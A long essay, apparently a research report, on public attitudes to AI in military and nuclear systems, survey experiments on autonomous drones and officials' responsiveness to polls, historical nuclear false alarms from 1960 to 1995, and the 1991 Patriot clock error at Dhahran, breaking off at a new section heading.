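Many people expect a nuclear war, whatever the cause. In a YouGov poll, 46 per cent of Americans thought the United States was likely to get into one within ten years, and 37 per cent thought it unlikely. Yeni Şafak's *Nearly half of Americans fear nuclear war within next decade* (2025) reported the poll in late November. In an August 2025 survey for YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Americans could choose up to three likely causes of human extinction. Nuclear war came first with 55 per cent, ahead of climate change with 34 and a pandemic with 26. According to *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, the public puts the chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2045 at about twice the experts' estimate.

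These figures do not show how people think a nuclear war would begin. Someone who expects a president to order a strike in anger gives the same answer as someone who expects a computer to mistake a flock of birds for missiles. In the November poll, 57 per cent of Democrats and 37 per cent of Republicans thought a nuclear war was likely. Both groups face the same risk from a faulty early warning system, so much of that gap probably reflects their views of the president.

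Specialists have answered questions closer to the subject. *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, a survey of people who work in national security, reports fears about bringing AI into nuclear systems. The survey is by the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, and was funded by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against the dangers of advanced AI.

Even a widespread fear may matter little to the people who hold it. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered American voters in May and June 2026. In the poll, 27 per cent of voters thought it likely that AI would cause human extinction, but only 6 per cent of all voters named AI as one of their two most important issues. Twenty-five per cent thought extinction possible and did not put AI among those two issues. That leaves about 2 per cent who both expected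 AI to end humanity and treated it as a priority. If people regard errors in military AI in the same way, a poll showing that most of them share the fear could be a poor guide to how they will vote.

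## Whether the risk of error changes people's minds

Polls can show that people who dislike autonomous weapons also expect them to malfunction, but not that one opinion causes the other. Some opponents who gave technical failure as a reason in the Ipsos poll might have opposed the weapons anyway and chosen failure from the list because it sounded sensible. To find out, researchers have to change what people believe about errors and see whether their support for the weapons changes too.

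A survey experiment can test whether the risk of error changes people's minds by randomly giving them different versions of a questionnaire. One group might read that a weapon often hits the wrong target, and another that it seldom does. Random assignment should make the groups alike on average in age, politics and attitude to robots, so if their answers differ by more than chance would produce, the information must be the cause. The method cannot show how long the effect lasts, or whether people would believe the same information if it came from a government.

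### A choice between two drones

Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka ran such an experiment with 999 American adults from 7 to 9 June 2022 (*Algorithmic Aversion?*, 2023). Respondents read that their country had joined a United Nations-backed force fighting the Islamist group Boko Haram in Nigeria, and that there seemed to be a training camp in a nearby village. The commander could attack with a remote-controlled drone, whose targets are chosen by a human pilot, or an autonomous one, whose targets are chosen by a computer program. Either would keep the troops out of danger but might kill civilians mistaken for insurgents.

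Respondents said which drone they wanted the commander to use. Anyone who answered "neither" then had to pick one, so the results show which drone people preferred but not how many approved of the strike.

The researchers split the respondents into five groups of about 200. The control group read nothing about the size of the risk to civilians. The other groups read figures that supposedly came from previous operations. Two groups read that both drones were equally likely to mistake civilians for insurgents, and one of these also read that officers would be accountable for any unlawful killing. The last two groups read that the remote-controlled drone was riskier, with a small difference in one group and a large difference in the other.

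Only 7 per cent of the control group chose the autonomous drone. The other results are odds ratios, which have to be converted into percentages. The odds of a choice are the share of people who make it divided by the share who do not, so the control group's odds were 7 to 93, or 0.075. Among people who read that the risks were equal, the odds were 2.011 times as high, or 0.151, which means about 13 per cent of them chose the autonomous drone. The same calculation gives approximate percentages for the other results.

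| What the group read | Odds ratio | Compared with | Approximate share choosing the autonomous drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the size of the risk | – | – | 7% |
| Equal risk | 2.011 | No information | 13% |
| Equal risk, with accountable officers | 1.219 | Equal risk | 16% |
| Remote-controlled drone a little riskier | 10.24 | Equal risk | 61% |
| Remote-controlled drone much riskier | 1.241 | A little riskier | 66% |

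The jump from 13 to 61 per cent is far too large to be due to chance. The final rise to 66 per cent could easily be chance, so people seem to have cared much more about which drone was safer than about how much safer it was. The early rise from 7 to 13 per cent stops being statistically significant if the researchers weight the sample to match the American population, or leave out people who misremembered the risk they had read about.

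Respondents may accept almost any weapon against terrorists, so the choice of Boko Haram as the enemy could have inflated support. Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues addressed this in *Mind over Metal*, a later experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. They varied the risk of hitting the wrong target and whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state. According to Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, people in all four countries reacted similarly to the risk, and the type of enemy made no significant difference. Chinese respondents were more supportive overall.

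### Why so few chose the autonomous drone

*Algorithmic Aversion?* showed the control group's version to a separate sample of 300 Americans and asked them to guess the risks. On average, they put the chance of misidentification at about 55 per cent for the autonomous drone and 37 per cent for the remote-controlled one. The control group probably made similar assumptions. Many in the group wrote that a person could better tell civilians from insurgents, or that AI was not yet advanced enough to do so.

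In the separate sample, the odds of choosing the autonomous drone rose by about 3.6% for each unit of advantage that people gave it. If a unit is one percentage point, closing the 18-point gap would multiply the odds by about 1.9. In the main experiment, telling people that the risks were equal should have closed the same gap, and it multiplied the odds by 2.011. The similarity may be partly coincidence, but it supports the idea that expecting errors reduced support in the control group.

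Even when both drones posed the same risk to civilians, about 87 per cent preferred the remote-controlled one. They must have had other reasons for wanting a human pilot, but for many of them those reasons were weak, because they gave up the preference once it meant a higher risk of killing civilians.

Accountability made less difference than the focus groups might suggest. Telling people that officers would answer for unlawful deaths had no detectable effect in the main experiment or in a larger repeat. In a further survey of 1,037 Americans, 57 per cent thought it would be harder to hold anyone legally accountable for deaths caused by an autonomous drone, but this belief did not predict which drone they chose. Only 8 of the 216 people in the control group mentioned responsibility in their own words. Respondents may have assumed that someone would be held responsible anyway, doubted that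 the officers really would be, or cared about who was to blame without basing their choice of weapon on it.

### Objections that a lower error rate does not remove

About a third of respondents still preferred the remote-controlled drone after reading that it was much more dangerous to civilians. Some may not have believed the figures, and others may have objected on principle, like the person in the control group who wrote that killing "needs to be done by human hands".

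A month later, 836 of the original respondents answered questions about human dignity, including whether only humans should be allowed to kill other humans. Those most concerned about dignity were less likely to have chosen the autonomous drone. But the researchers could not detect this link among people who had read that the autonomous drone was safer. This evidence is weaker than the main experiment's because researchers cannot randomly assign people a concern for dignity.

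Horowitz and Maxey (2026), in *Morally opposed?*, offer a way to make sense of these mixed reactions by asking whether a person's opinion is a moral conviction, and whether it concerns the weapon itself or its results. Someone who believes that no machine should ever decide to kill has a moral objection to the weapon itself, and a lower error rate should not change their mind. Someone who believes it is wrong to endanger civilians also has a moral objection, but might come to prefer an autonomous weapon that endangered fewer of them. Others have no moral conviction on the subject but doubt that the weapon works, or distrust new technology. In an earlier draft, Horowitz and Maxey (2020) called the four types "moral instinct", "moral outcome", "operational outcome" and "technology skeptics".

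Researchers tested the idea in two waves of a large American election survey. Moral conviction was common, but people opposed the weapons for varied reasons, and some opinions depended on results, especially the protection of civilians. A poll that counts moral objections therefore cannot show how many opponents would change their minds if the weapons became more accurate.

However, some people consider more than the death toll. Peace Research Center Prague's *What makes a weapon too horrific to use?* describes an experiment in which Americans judged military strikes that varied in expected civilian deaths, chance of success and type of weapon. They preferred strikes that killed fewer civilians, even if those strikes were somewhat less likely to succeed, but the type of weapon still mattered when expected deaths and chance of success were the same.

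The Prague researchers conclude that the public will support autonomous weapons if they prove better at telling targets from civilians, so limits on the weapons may be hard to sustain. This goes somewhat beyond their evidence, because their respondents had no reason to dispute the figures they read. In a real debate, the armed forces, manufacturers and campaigners would probably argue over them. A person could also prefer one drone to another for a single strike and still want a treaty that bans autonomous weapons everywhere. Most respondents in the University of Maryland survey wanted such a treaty.

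### Whether films create the fear

Charli Carpenter and Kevin Young, American political scientists, tested whether science fiction makes people oppose autonomous weapons, and described the results for the website Good Authority. They showed a representative sample of 1,000 Americans a list of popular films and series, several about killer robots, and asked which ones they had seen. Half the sample answered before giving their views on autonomous weapons, so that the films would be fresh in their minds, and half answered afterwards.

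The reminder made no significant difference overall, and neither did calling the weapons "killer robots". An earlier test by Carpenter also found that the label did not change support for a campaign to ban the weapons. People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed, especially if the film questions came first.

These results offer some reassurance to anyone who suspects that campaigners frighten the public with the name they use for these weapons, but they are weaker evidence about the effect of films. The researchers randomised who was reminded of films, not who had watched them, so science fiction fans may have been more wary of such weapons to begin with. If most Americans have already absorbed the idea of murderous machines from popular culture, a list of film titles may also be too small a prompt to have any further effect.

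### From a wrong target to a nuclear war

The drone experiments tested fear of error but not fear of escalation. They covered a machine misidentifying a target and a strike killing civilians, but respondents did not read that another government might retaliate or that a wider war might follow. Someone could accept an autonomous drone because it would kill fewer villagers and still fear that similar software would start a war.

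Carpenter had noticed a similar omission in an earlier experiment by Michael Horowitz, who found that opposition to autonomous weapons weakened when the weapons had military advantages over the alternatives. In Duck of Minerva's *How Not to Measure the Public Conscience* (2016), Carpenter objected that the scenarios all favoured the weapons. They left out civilian deaths, robots "going haywire" and a greater likelihood of war, although people had raised these worries in Carpenter's survey. In *Building Social Science Knowledge on Public Attitudes and Autonomous Weapons* (2016), Horowitz welcomed the debate and credited Carpenter's survey as the starting point for the experiment. The Prague team later included civilian deaths, but not the likelihood of war.

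*Examining public support for Ukraine's defense against autocratic aggression*, by Rudolph, Haggerty and Thurner, reports survey experiments with 10,011 people in the United States, Britain, Germany, France and Italy. According to LMU, the Munich university where the project was based, the danger of nuclear escalation reduced support for military aid to Ukraine, while the economic burden had little effect. The results show that the prospect of nuclear war can affect people's choices even when they sympathise with the cause, though the experiments did not concern AI.

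It is harder to say what error rate people should accept when the result could be nuclear war. If a drone picks the wrong target in one strike out of ten, the armed forces can count the mistakes, compare the drone with other weapons and withdraw it. The respondents in the drone experiment could rely on figures from previous operations. No such figures exist for nuclear launches on a false alarm, and the first such launch might leave nobody able to improve the system.

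If a government decided to tolerate one mistaken launch in 10,000 years, testers would need about 30,000 years of faultless operation to show with 95 per cent confidence that a system met that standard. This follows from a standard statistical rule that *n* years without a mistake give 95 per cent confidence that the yearly rate is below about 3/*n*. Testers could simulate many of those years, but the result would be reliable only to the extent that the simulated crises resembled real ones.

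Even if the rate of mistaken launches were proven, people could still disagree on moral grounds about how bad the risk is. If a mistaken launch killed 100 million people, one launch in 10,000 years would average 10,000 deaths a year. Someone who cares only about the average would consider this as bad as a conventional weapon that killed 10,000 people by mistake every year, but someone else might think the nuclear system far worse because it could destroy whole societies and leave survivors no way to recover.

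Nuclear forces that rely on people and older computers can also launch by mistake, so the risk cannot be zero as long as states keep these weapons. The obvious standard, that no error rate is tolerable, is therefore less practical than asking whether new software makes a mistaken launch more or less likely than the arrangements it would replace. This resembles the choice between the two drones, except that nobody has a record of past launches to compare. A government that cannot measure the risk can still limit what the software may do and give people enough time to check it.

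### Whether officials respond to public opinion

Public fear can affect nuclear policy only if the people who make or advise on policy take notice of it. In *Atomic responsiveness*, Smetana, Sukin and colleagues (2025) tested this with 103 members of the British Parliament and with government employees who worked on policy, 406 of them British and 420 American. Between October 2024 and January 2025, participants imagined being their country's national security adviser and read memos about three fictional crises. Each memo included a poll showing that more than 80 per cent of the public either supported or opposed a nuclear strike, with the version chosen at random.

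In one hypothetical crisis, Iran had killed at least 4,700 American or British troops with missiles and nerve agents. Participants said how likely they were to advise a nuclear response and how likely their leader was to prefer one. In another, Pakistan had used nuclear weapons against Indian forces, and participants judged how likely India's prime minister was to prefer nuclear retaliation. The table gives the share who answered "likely", first when the public opposed a strike and then when it supported one.

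| Participants | Would advise a nuclear strike on Iran | Expected their own leader to prefer one | Expected India's leader to prefer one on Pakistan |
|---|---|---|---|
| American government employees | 34% / 57% | 48% / 67% | 61% / 82% |
| British government employees | 26% / 42% | 37% / 59% | 58% / 83% |
| British parliamentarians | 19% / 35% | 23% / 36% | 64% / 77% |

The parliamentarians' advice on Iran shifted by 16 percentage points, the same as the British government employees' advice. But with only 103 parliamentarians, the result narrowly missed the usual .05 threshold for statistical significance (p = .054). The change in what they expected of their own leader was far from significant. A third of the government employees saw no poll, and their answers generally fell between those of employees who saw a poll showing public support and those who saw one showing opposition. This suggests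 that public opposition can restrain officials and that public support can make them more willing to use nuclear weapons.

Polls had less influence in the third crisis, in which North Korea had launched two nuclear missiles at an aircraft carrier group and the South Korean port of Busan. Support for a nuclear response was 9 to 11 points higher when polls showed that the public wanted one, but the difference was statistically significant only among British government employees. This scenario is the closest to a false alarm, since a leader who believes a false warning also believes that the enemy has fired first. A president with seven minutes to decide would have no time to consult public opinion.

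The public is more likely to have influence months or years earlier, when governments decide what software to allow in nuclear command and control. Smetana and colleagues did not test such decisions, but they cite an experiment on a less urgent military question. In that study, British parliamentarians' support for military patrols in the South China Sea was 19 points higher when they learned that the public was in favour.

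## False alarms in nuclear warning systems

Incorrect missile warnings, a fear that came up in the British focus groups, have already happened. American, Soviet and Russian warning systems have all reported attacks when there were none, and in every known case people decided not to launch. The evidence is much better for the American alarms, because senators, auditors and military officers investigated them soon afterwards. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, writes that documents on Soviet accidents are virtually nonexistent, so historians rely on memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories.

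### The Moon over Greenland, 1960

The United States' first missile-warning radar, at Thule in Greenland, began operating on 30 September 1960. Five days later, the rising Moon passed through the lower and then the upper of the radar's two fan-shaped beams. The display at NORAD, the command that monitors for attacks on North America, went to level five, the highest alarm level at the time.

A radar measures distance by timing echoes. The radar at Thule was meant to detect missiles up to 4,800 kilometres away, but it was powerful enough to pick up echoes from the Moon, 384,400 kilometres away. These took about two and a half seconds to return, and by then the radar had sent many more pulses. A computer that matched an old echo to a new pulse would place the Moon within missile range.

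NORAD's staff did not believe the alarm, because the computers predicted no points of impact, according to the Air Defense Command's *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*. Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues write in *The Evolution of US Strategic Command and Control and Warning 1945-1972* that Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles, also treated the alarm as false. The Moon took 20 minutes to climb from one beam to the other, by which time a real missile would probably have landed. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York that week for a United Nations session, so it would have been an odd time for a surprise attack.

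*Radars for the Detection and Tracking of Ballistic Missiles, Satellites, and Planets*, by Stone and Banner, describes a further check at Thule itself. A captain who suspected a fault switched off the transmitter in the sector raising the alarm, saw the echoes stop, and concluded that they came from the Moon. The test ruled out a fault in the receiver, but echoes from a missile would also have stopped, so the captain must have had another reason to suspect the Moon. Stone and Banner date the alarm to 6 September, before the radar's official start, so their account may be unreliable on other details.

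Wright (2015) gives a more dramatic version in *The Moon and Nuclear War*, writing that the signals indicated a massive Soviet attack with 99.9 per cent certainty. The two official histories confirm that NORAD received an alarm, but in both accounts people quickly dismissed it.

Of the known false alarms, the one caused by radar echoes from the Moon comes closest to the complaint in the focus groups that designers don't think every option through. Nobody had programmed the computer to account for the Moon. Engineers solved the problem by changing the radar's frequency every two seconds, so that lunar echoes came back on a frequency it had stopped using. Electrical interference from passing vehicles then set off more false alarms, as did satellites and their fragments later, and engineers fixed each problem only after it had raised an alarm.

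### A simulated attack on live screens, 1979

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon's command centre showed 1,400 Soviet missiles approaching North America. NORAD launched ten fighters, and the aircraft from which the president would direct a nuclear war took off without him.

According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), which draws on declassified papers, NORAD was testing its computers with software that simulated a Soviet missile attack, and the simulation somehow reached the live warning display. Many accounts, including the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, attribute the alarm to a technician who loaded a training tape by mistake. But NORAD's investigators tried for four months to reproduce the failure and could not. Their commander, Hartinger (1980), told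 the head of the Air Force that the cause might have been human error, computer error or both.

NORAD took eight minutes to reach a conclusion, according to a later National Security Archive publication. NORAD officers told Senator Gary Hart that almost from the start they had thought the alarm was very probably false. The radars showed no missiles, and relations with Moscow were calm enough that a surprise attack seemed unlikely. Accounts differ on how far the nuclear forces reacted. Kimball (2019) writes that bombers and missiles went on full alert, while Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip*, citing the New York Times, describes a "low level alert" at missile bases.

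NORAD's mistake was to test the simulation software on computers connected to live screens. It had asked for separate test computers, but the request failed for lack of funds. After the alarm, it got them for $16 million. The software itself seems to have produced the simulated attack its programmers intended, so this failure does not fit neatly into any of the three sources set out earlier (a flaw in the code, an unforeseen case, or a wrong output from a system working as built).

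Five days later the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote to President Jimmy Carter that the episode was "fraught with a tremendous danger". He was most worried by press reports that nobody had told America's leaders about the warning. The Americans replied that his complaint was "inaccurate and unacceptable". Marshal Shulman, the State Department's adviser on Soviet affairs, thought the reply was insulting and wrote privately that such alarms were not rare and that people had become complacent about them.

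### The faulty chip, 1980

NORAD tested its lines to the other command posts by sending them a constant stream of messages. Each message had the same format as a real warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. In 1980 a faulty 46-cent chip began replacing some of those zeros with 2s.

On 28 May, SAC's display showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds, too briefly for anyone to act. The serious alarm came at about 2:26 a.m. Washington time on 3 June. The Senate report *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980) and Defense Secretary Harold Brown's memo to Carter, *False Missile Alert* (Department of Defense, 1980), allow a close reconstruction.

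| Time after the first false display | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | SAC's screen shows two missiles launched from submarines |
| 18 seconds | The number rises, soon reaching 200; SAC telephones NORAD, which has no sign of an attack |
| Under 2 minutes | SAC orders bomber crews to their aircraft to start engines |
| 6 minutes | After a brief lull, SAC's screen shows 2,020 land-based missiles |
| 12 minutes | The Pentagon's screen shows 200 submarine missiles, and later 220 land-based missiles that have supposedly already landed |
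| Before 32 minutes | Senior officers confer; a Pacific command plane takes off; NORAD confirms there is no attack |
| 32–33 minutes | The conference ends and SAC stands its crews down |

Hart and Goldwater found that the command posts had all concluded within minutes that the data were wrong, because the satellites and radars had detected nothing, the numbers did not follow the pattern of a real attack, and the screens at different command posts showed different numbers. SAC still sent its crews to their bombers, because bombers on the ground would not survive a real attack and the crews could easily stop their engines.

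Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, may have believed the warning for longer. Robert Gates, later the CIA's director, wrote that an aide woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report a Soviet attack, then called again to say that it involved 2,200 missiles. Brzezinski was convinced that the United States had to hit back, and was a minute from telephoning Carter when the aide called a third time to say that other warning systems showed nothing. The National Security Archive dates these calls to November 1979, and Kimball dates them to June 1980. June fits better because the June alarm began at 2:26 a.m. and the chip produced numbers made of 2s and zeros.

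NORAD's technicians added a software check to catch the error if it came back. It came back on 6 June, but the check did not identify it immediately, and SAC's crews started their engines again. NORAD then switched to a backup computer. Brown later told Carter that investigators could not make the suspect chip fail again in tests.

The cause was a broken component, which the focus groups' theory of badly written programs does not cover, but the surrounding software was also poorly designed. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO, attributed the 1979 and 1980 failures to faulty procedures and too few software checks on outgoing messages. NORAD could not see what it was sending because its own screens received their data by another route. Of the five cases described here, this is the closest to a flaw in code, though the code lacked a check rather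 than containing a wrong instruction.

GAO thought NORAD could have prevented these failures but was less hopeful about two other alarms from the same period. On 3 October 1979 a radar on the Oregon coast mistook a falling rocket body for a missile from a submarine. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) describes how Brzezinski's military assistant, woken by the news, wondered "how to use the remaining four or five minutes". In March 1980 the Soviet Union fired four missiles in a training exercise, and one seemed to be heading for the United States. GAO wrote that such alarms could happen again because "no system can be built to cover all exceptions".

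### Petrov and the satellites, 1983

On the night of 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported several missiles launched from the United States. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, checked for visual confirmation, judged the alarm false and reported this to the higher command centre.

The usual explanation is that sunlight reflected off high clouds. Soviet satellites were aimed across the edge of the Earth so that a rocket's heat would stand out against dark space. Briefly that night, the Sun, the clouds and a satellite lined up. The system seems to have worked as built but could not distinguish this reflection from a launch. Its designers had also failed to rule out this case, so two of the three sources of failure overlap.

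Petrov later told interviewers that he doubted the warning because the system had reported only five missiles, and an American first strike would have used far more. He also cited the system's newness and the lack of confirmation from ground radars. He admitted he had been far from certain.

The alarm was more dangerous because relations between the superpowers were extremely tense. Arms Control Wonk (2019) describes Soviet leaders as convinced that the Reagan administration intended to fight a nuclear war. In that account, Petrov broke the rules by not notifying his superiors. According to Podvig, Petrov did notify them, but told them the alarm was false. If Podvig is right, other officers knew of the alarm and could have questioned Petrov's judgement.

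Several steps would have remained between a warning from Petrov and a launch, though many accounts credit him with preventing a nuclear war. As Podvig reconstructs the Soviet procedure, the General Staff's command centre would have had to validate the alarm and call together the country's leaders, who could then have sent a "preliminary command". This command made it physically possible to transmit a launch order but did not itself order a launch. The General Staff would then normally have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil before anyone ordered a launch. Even then, the leaders could have chosen not to retaliate.

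The Soviet Union had considered launch on warning in the late 1960s but decided against making it the main plan, because its radars gave too little notice and it expected enough missiles to survive an attack. Podvig notes that the command system still made such a launch technically possible. Frightened leaders could therefore have departed from the plan, and no document shows what they would have done that night.

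### The Norwegian rocket, 1995

On 25 January 1995, scientists launched a large research rocket from an island off northern Norway to study the northern lights. Norway had told Russia in advance, but the notice did not reach the radar crews. *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons*, a paper from the Union of Concerned Scientists, uses the launch to show how accurate data can be ambiguous. The radar tracked a real rocket, but on the screen it looked like a missile from an American submarine.

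The alarm reached President Boris Yeltsin, but within minutes the Russians could see that the rocket was not coming towards them. Yeltsin announced the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. Because a single missile exploding high above Russia could have blinded its radars before a larger attack, some analysts consider this the closest any leader has come to a launch decision.

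The briefcase was less alarming than it sounds. In Podvig's account, it is a terminal for sending the preliminary command, which has a deliberately lower threshold than a launch. The warning system also distinguishes "a single target" from "a massive launch", and Podvig cites a former Soviet official who thought leaders might not have retaliated even for a single nuclear explosion. Moscow and Washington were also on fairly good terms in 1995, unlike in 1983. The main failure was that somebody did not pass on a message, which had nothing to do with code.

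### What caught the errors

A second source of data helped expose the American false alarms of 1979 and 1980, and Petrov also cited the lack of radar confirmation as a reason for doubt. At Thule, people had no second system to check, so they relied on oddities in the alarm itself. Political calm also helped, because a report of an attack is easier to doubt when the other side has no reason to attack. A small calculation shows how much the two safeguards, a second data source and political calm, depend on each other.

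Suppose the chance of a real attack is one in a million on a quiet day and one in a thousand on a day of severe crisis. Suppose two sensors never miss an attack, but each raises a false alarm on one day in a hundred. If their errors are independent, both will raise a false alarm on the same day once in 10,000 days on average. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that a warning is true by combining the chance of an attack before the warning with the new evidence.

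| Setting | One sensor reports an attack | Both sensors report an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Quiet day | 0.01% | 1% |
| Severe crisis | 9% | 91% |

These figures are invented, but many others would show the same pattern. On a quiet day, an officer could doubt an attack even if two sensors reported one. In a crisis, two such reports would mean an attack was very likely, as long as the sensors' errors were independent. If the same fault could trigger both sensors, the second report would add no information, and the true probability in the bottom right-hand corner would be 9 per cent.

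People also caught errors by asking whether the reported attack made sense. Two hundred real missiles would not vanish from a screen, 220 could not land without anyone noticing, and a country starting a nuclear war would be unlikely to launch only five. These judgements required little knowledge of the software, but they did require a general idea of what an attack would look like and time to think.

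### What AI would change

AI could improve the first of these safeguards. A machine-learning system trained on many years of satellite images might have recognised sunlight on clouds. Another that compared the messages at every command post could have detected within seconds that the numbers differed. Software could also check a launch against published notices of research flights, so a lost message would matter less.

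The danger is that AI may combine separate sources into a single conclusion. In 1980, the same boards showed both the sensor readings and the false missile counts, so officers could see that they disagreed. SAC and the Pentagon also received data on submarine missiles both directly from sensors and through NORAD. If a learning system processed all of this and displayed only "attack, high confidence", a fault in it would affect every source, as in the corner of the table that shows 91 per cent instead of 9.

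AI would probably make it harder to spot a false alarm by asking whether the attack makes sense. The errors of 1980 were easy to spot because they were random. A learning system's errors might be more plausible, showing a sensible number of missiles on realistic paths. The simulated attack of 1979 was designed to look real in the same way, so officers had to check it against the sensors.

Warning software might take the political setting into account, though it cannot make that setting calmer. A system that raised its estimated probability of an attack during a crisis would be applying Bayes' rule correctly, but it would also be most likely to support a false alarm when leaders were already frightened. Hart and Goldwater recommended keeping the people who judge whether an attack is happening separate from those who decide how to respond. A single system that both assessed the threat and recommended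 a strike would remove that separation unless someone deliberately preserved it.

### Luck or safeguards

People who have studied these alarms disagree about how close the alarms came to causing war. *Too Close for Comfort*, published by the British think tank Chatham House, concludes that the world has been lucky and that individuals have several times prevented disaster, often by disobeying protocol. The French strategist Bruno Tertrais argues in *"On The Brink"—Really?* (2017) that no incident since the Second World War has come close to a nuclear war.

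American officials also disagreed about how serious the false alarms had been. Hart and Goldwater wrote that "in no way" had the United States been close to unleashing nuclear war in June 1980. GAO's auditors wrote a year later that the recent false warnings had "nearly caused an international crisis", and in 1985 GAO told Congress that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". These judgements are partly about different things, since an international crisis can end without war and a bomber that takes off too early can turn back.

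Part of the dispute is whether human judgement counts as a safeguard or as luck. Hart and Goldwater thought the system as a whole had worked in 1980, because people corrected the machines' errors. That view is reasonable for the American officers, who followed procedures that required them to compare sources. It is harder to apply to Petrov, since a different officer in his place might have passed the alarm on as genuine. Even then, several people would have had to make further mistakes before a launch.

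In the American cases, the number of steps left before any launch also supports the argument that safeguards work. Between January 1979 and June 1980, NORAD's alarms led to 147 conferences on possible threats. Four went on to the next level, where senior officers join, and none reached the final level, which brings in the president.

Scott Sagan, a Stanford political scientist whose archival research uncovered much of what historians know about these alarms, accepts that the safeguards held but doubts that they always would. According to the National Security Archive, Sagan argues that the outcome could have been worse if a false alarm had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a period of high tension. He sees the events as "normal accidents", which complex systems produce without any one person being at fault, and criticises officials for blaming a cheap chip or a wrong tape instead of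 the organisation. The failed software check of 6 June supports that criticism. But NORAD did learn something from 1979, since it launched no fighters in 1980.

Sagan's argument is persuasive because it does not depend on anyone having nearly launched a missile. False warnings during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 did not lead to war, which is some evidence against his argument, but leaders had less reason to hurry then. By the late 1970s, American war plans included an option to launch missiles while an attack was under way. William Odom, a White House aide, objected in 1979 that warning systems were "just not good enough" for this, according to the National Security Archive. Since 2020, Russia's published doctrine has listed reliable data on a missile launch as a possible ground for nuclear use, although Podvig doubts that this has replaced the older practice of waiting.

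A false alarm is also dangerous because the other side may react to the resulting military preparations. After the 1980 alarms, journalists asked whether Soviet officers might see American forces going on alert and raise their own alert. An American official would not rule it out, and said only, "I hope they have as secure a system as we do." The safeguards that let Washington confirm no attack was coming gave Moscow no way to know why American bombers had started their engines.

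### The alarms that nobody can study

None of the alarms in this history led to war, so researchers cannot compare them with alarms that the safeguards failed to catch. A second sensor, a sceptical officer and a week of low international tension each look effective because they were present when no war followed. The absence of accidental nuclear war since 1945 is evidence against each alarm having been extremely dangerous, but there have been too few serious alarms to tell whether the danger was small or moderate.

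Bennett argues that classified data will keep the known close calls a biased and incomplete sample, which can establish only a lower bound on the risk. The public did not learn of the 28 May 1980 alarm for decades. In a memo to Carter, Brown recommended fixing the computers "with a minimum of publicity". Hart and Goldwater learned that computers or communications equipment sent out false data two or three times a year, but that nobody had kept a record of each incident before June 1980.

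Podvig is more optimistic about the Soviet side and is fairly confident that the most serious incidents are known. Secret files would not necessarily make the past look more dangerous. They could contain an incident worse than Petrov's, or hundreds of alarms that officers dismissed in seconds and had little reason to mention in a memoir.

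## Deaths caused by errors in automated and AI-assisted weapons

No false alarm in a nuclear warning system is known to have killed anyone, but errors in conventional weapons have killed hundreds of people. Inquiries into these errors have often established how much of the fault lay with the machine and how much with its operators.

### A clock error at Dhahran, 1991

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit an American barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. It killed 28 soldiers and, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure*, wounded 97 people. A battery of Patriots, missiles that shoot down aircraft and other missiles, was guarding the nearby air base but did not fire. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) traces the failure to how the battery's computer converted time.

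When a Patriot radar detects something that might be a Scud, the software predicts where the object should appear next. It then processes only the echoes from that small area, called the range gate. If the object appears there, the system treats it as a Scud and can fire. The prediction depends on the object's speed and the time of the last detection, so an error in the time moves the range gate away from the target.

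The system's clock counted time in whole tenths of a second, which the software converted into seconds. One tenth has no exact binary form, just as one third has no exact decimal form, and the computer's registers held only 24 bits. GAO's figures are consistent with a stored value of 0.0999999046, which is about 0.0000000954 too small. Over the 3,600,000 tenths of a second in 100 hours, that shortfall adds up to about 0.343 seconds.

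| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift in range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

The target fell outside the range gate after about 20 hours of continuous running, and the battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100. The shift of 687 metres implies a missile speed of 2,000 metres a second, but GAO elsewhere gives a Scud's speed as 3,750 miles an hour, or about 1,680 metres a second. At that speed the shift would have been about 575 metres, which would still have put the target well outside the range gate.

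The mathematician Robert Skeel explained in *SIAM News* in 1992 that the slow clock mattered because programmers had added a more accurate time conversion to some parts of the software but not to every part that needed it. The computer was therefore subtracting an inaccurate time from an accurate one. If both readings had used the same conversion, most of the error should have cancelled, because the software needs only the time between two detections.

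The US Army had two weeks to prevent the deaths. The Patriot's designers had expected it to defend Europe against Soviet aircraft and to run for only a few hours in one place. American commanders in the Gulf chose not to attach data recorders, fearing that these might shut the system down, but the Israelis used them. On 11 February the Army received Israeli data showing that the range gate had shifted by 20 per cent after eight hours. At that rate the shift would reach 50 per cent, the point at which the system lost its target, after 20 hours, but Army officials did not work this out. They released corrected software on 16 February, and on 21 February they warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long was too long. Restarting the computer, which took no more than 90 seconds, would have reset the clock. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after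 the attack.

This resembles the British focus groups' fear that a badly written program could cause many deaths, although here the deaths came from the weapon's failure to fire. Having a human in the loop gave little protection because the software never presented the Scud as a target.

### Airliners and allied aircraft

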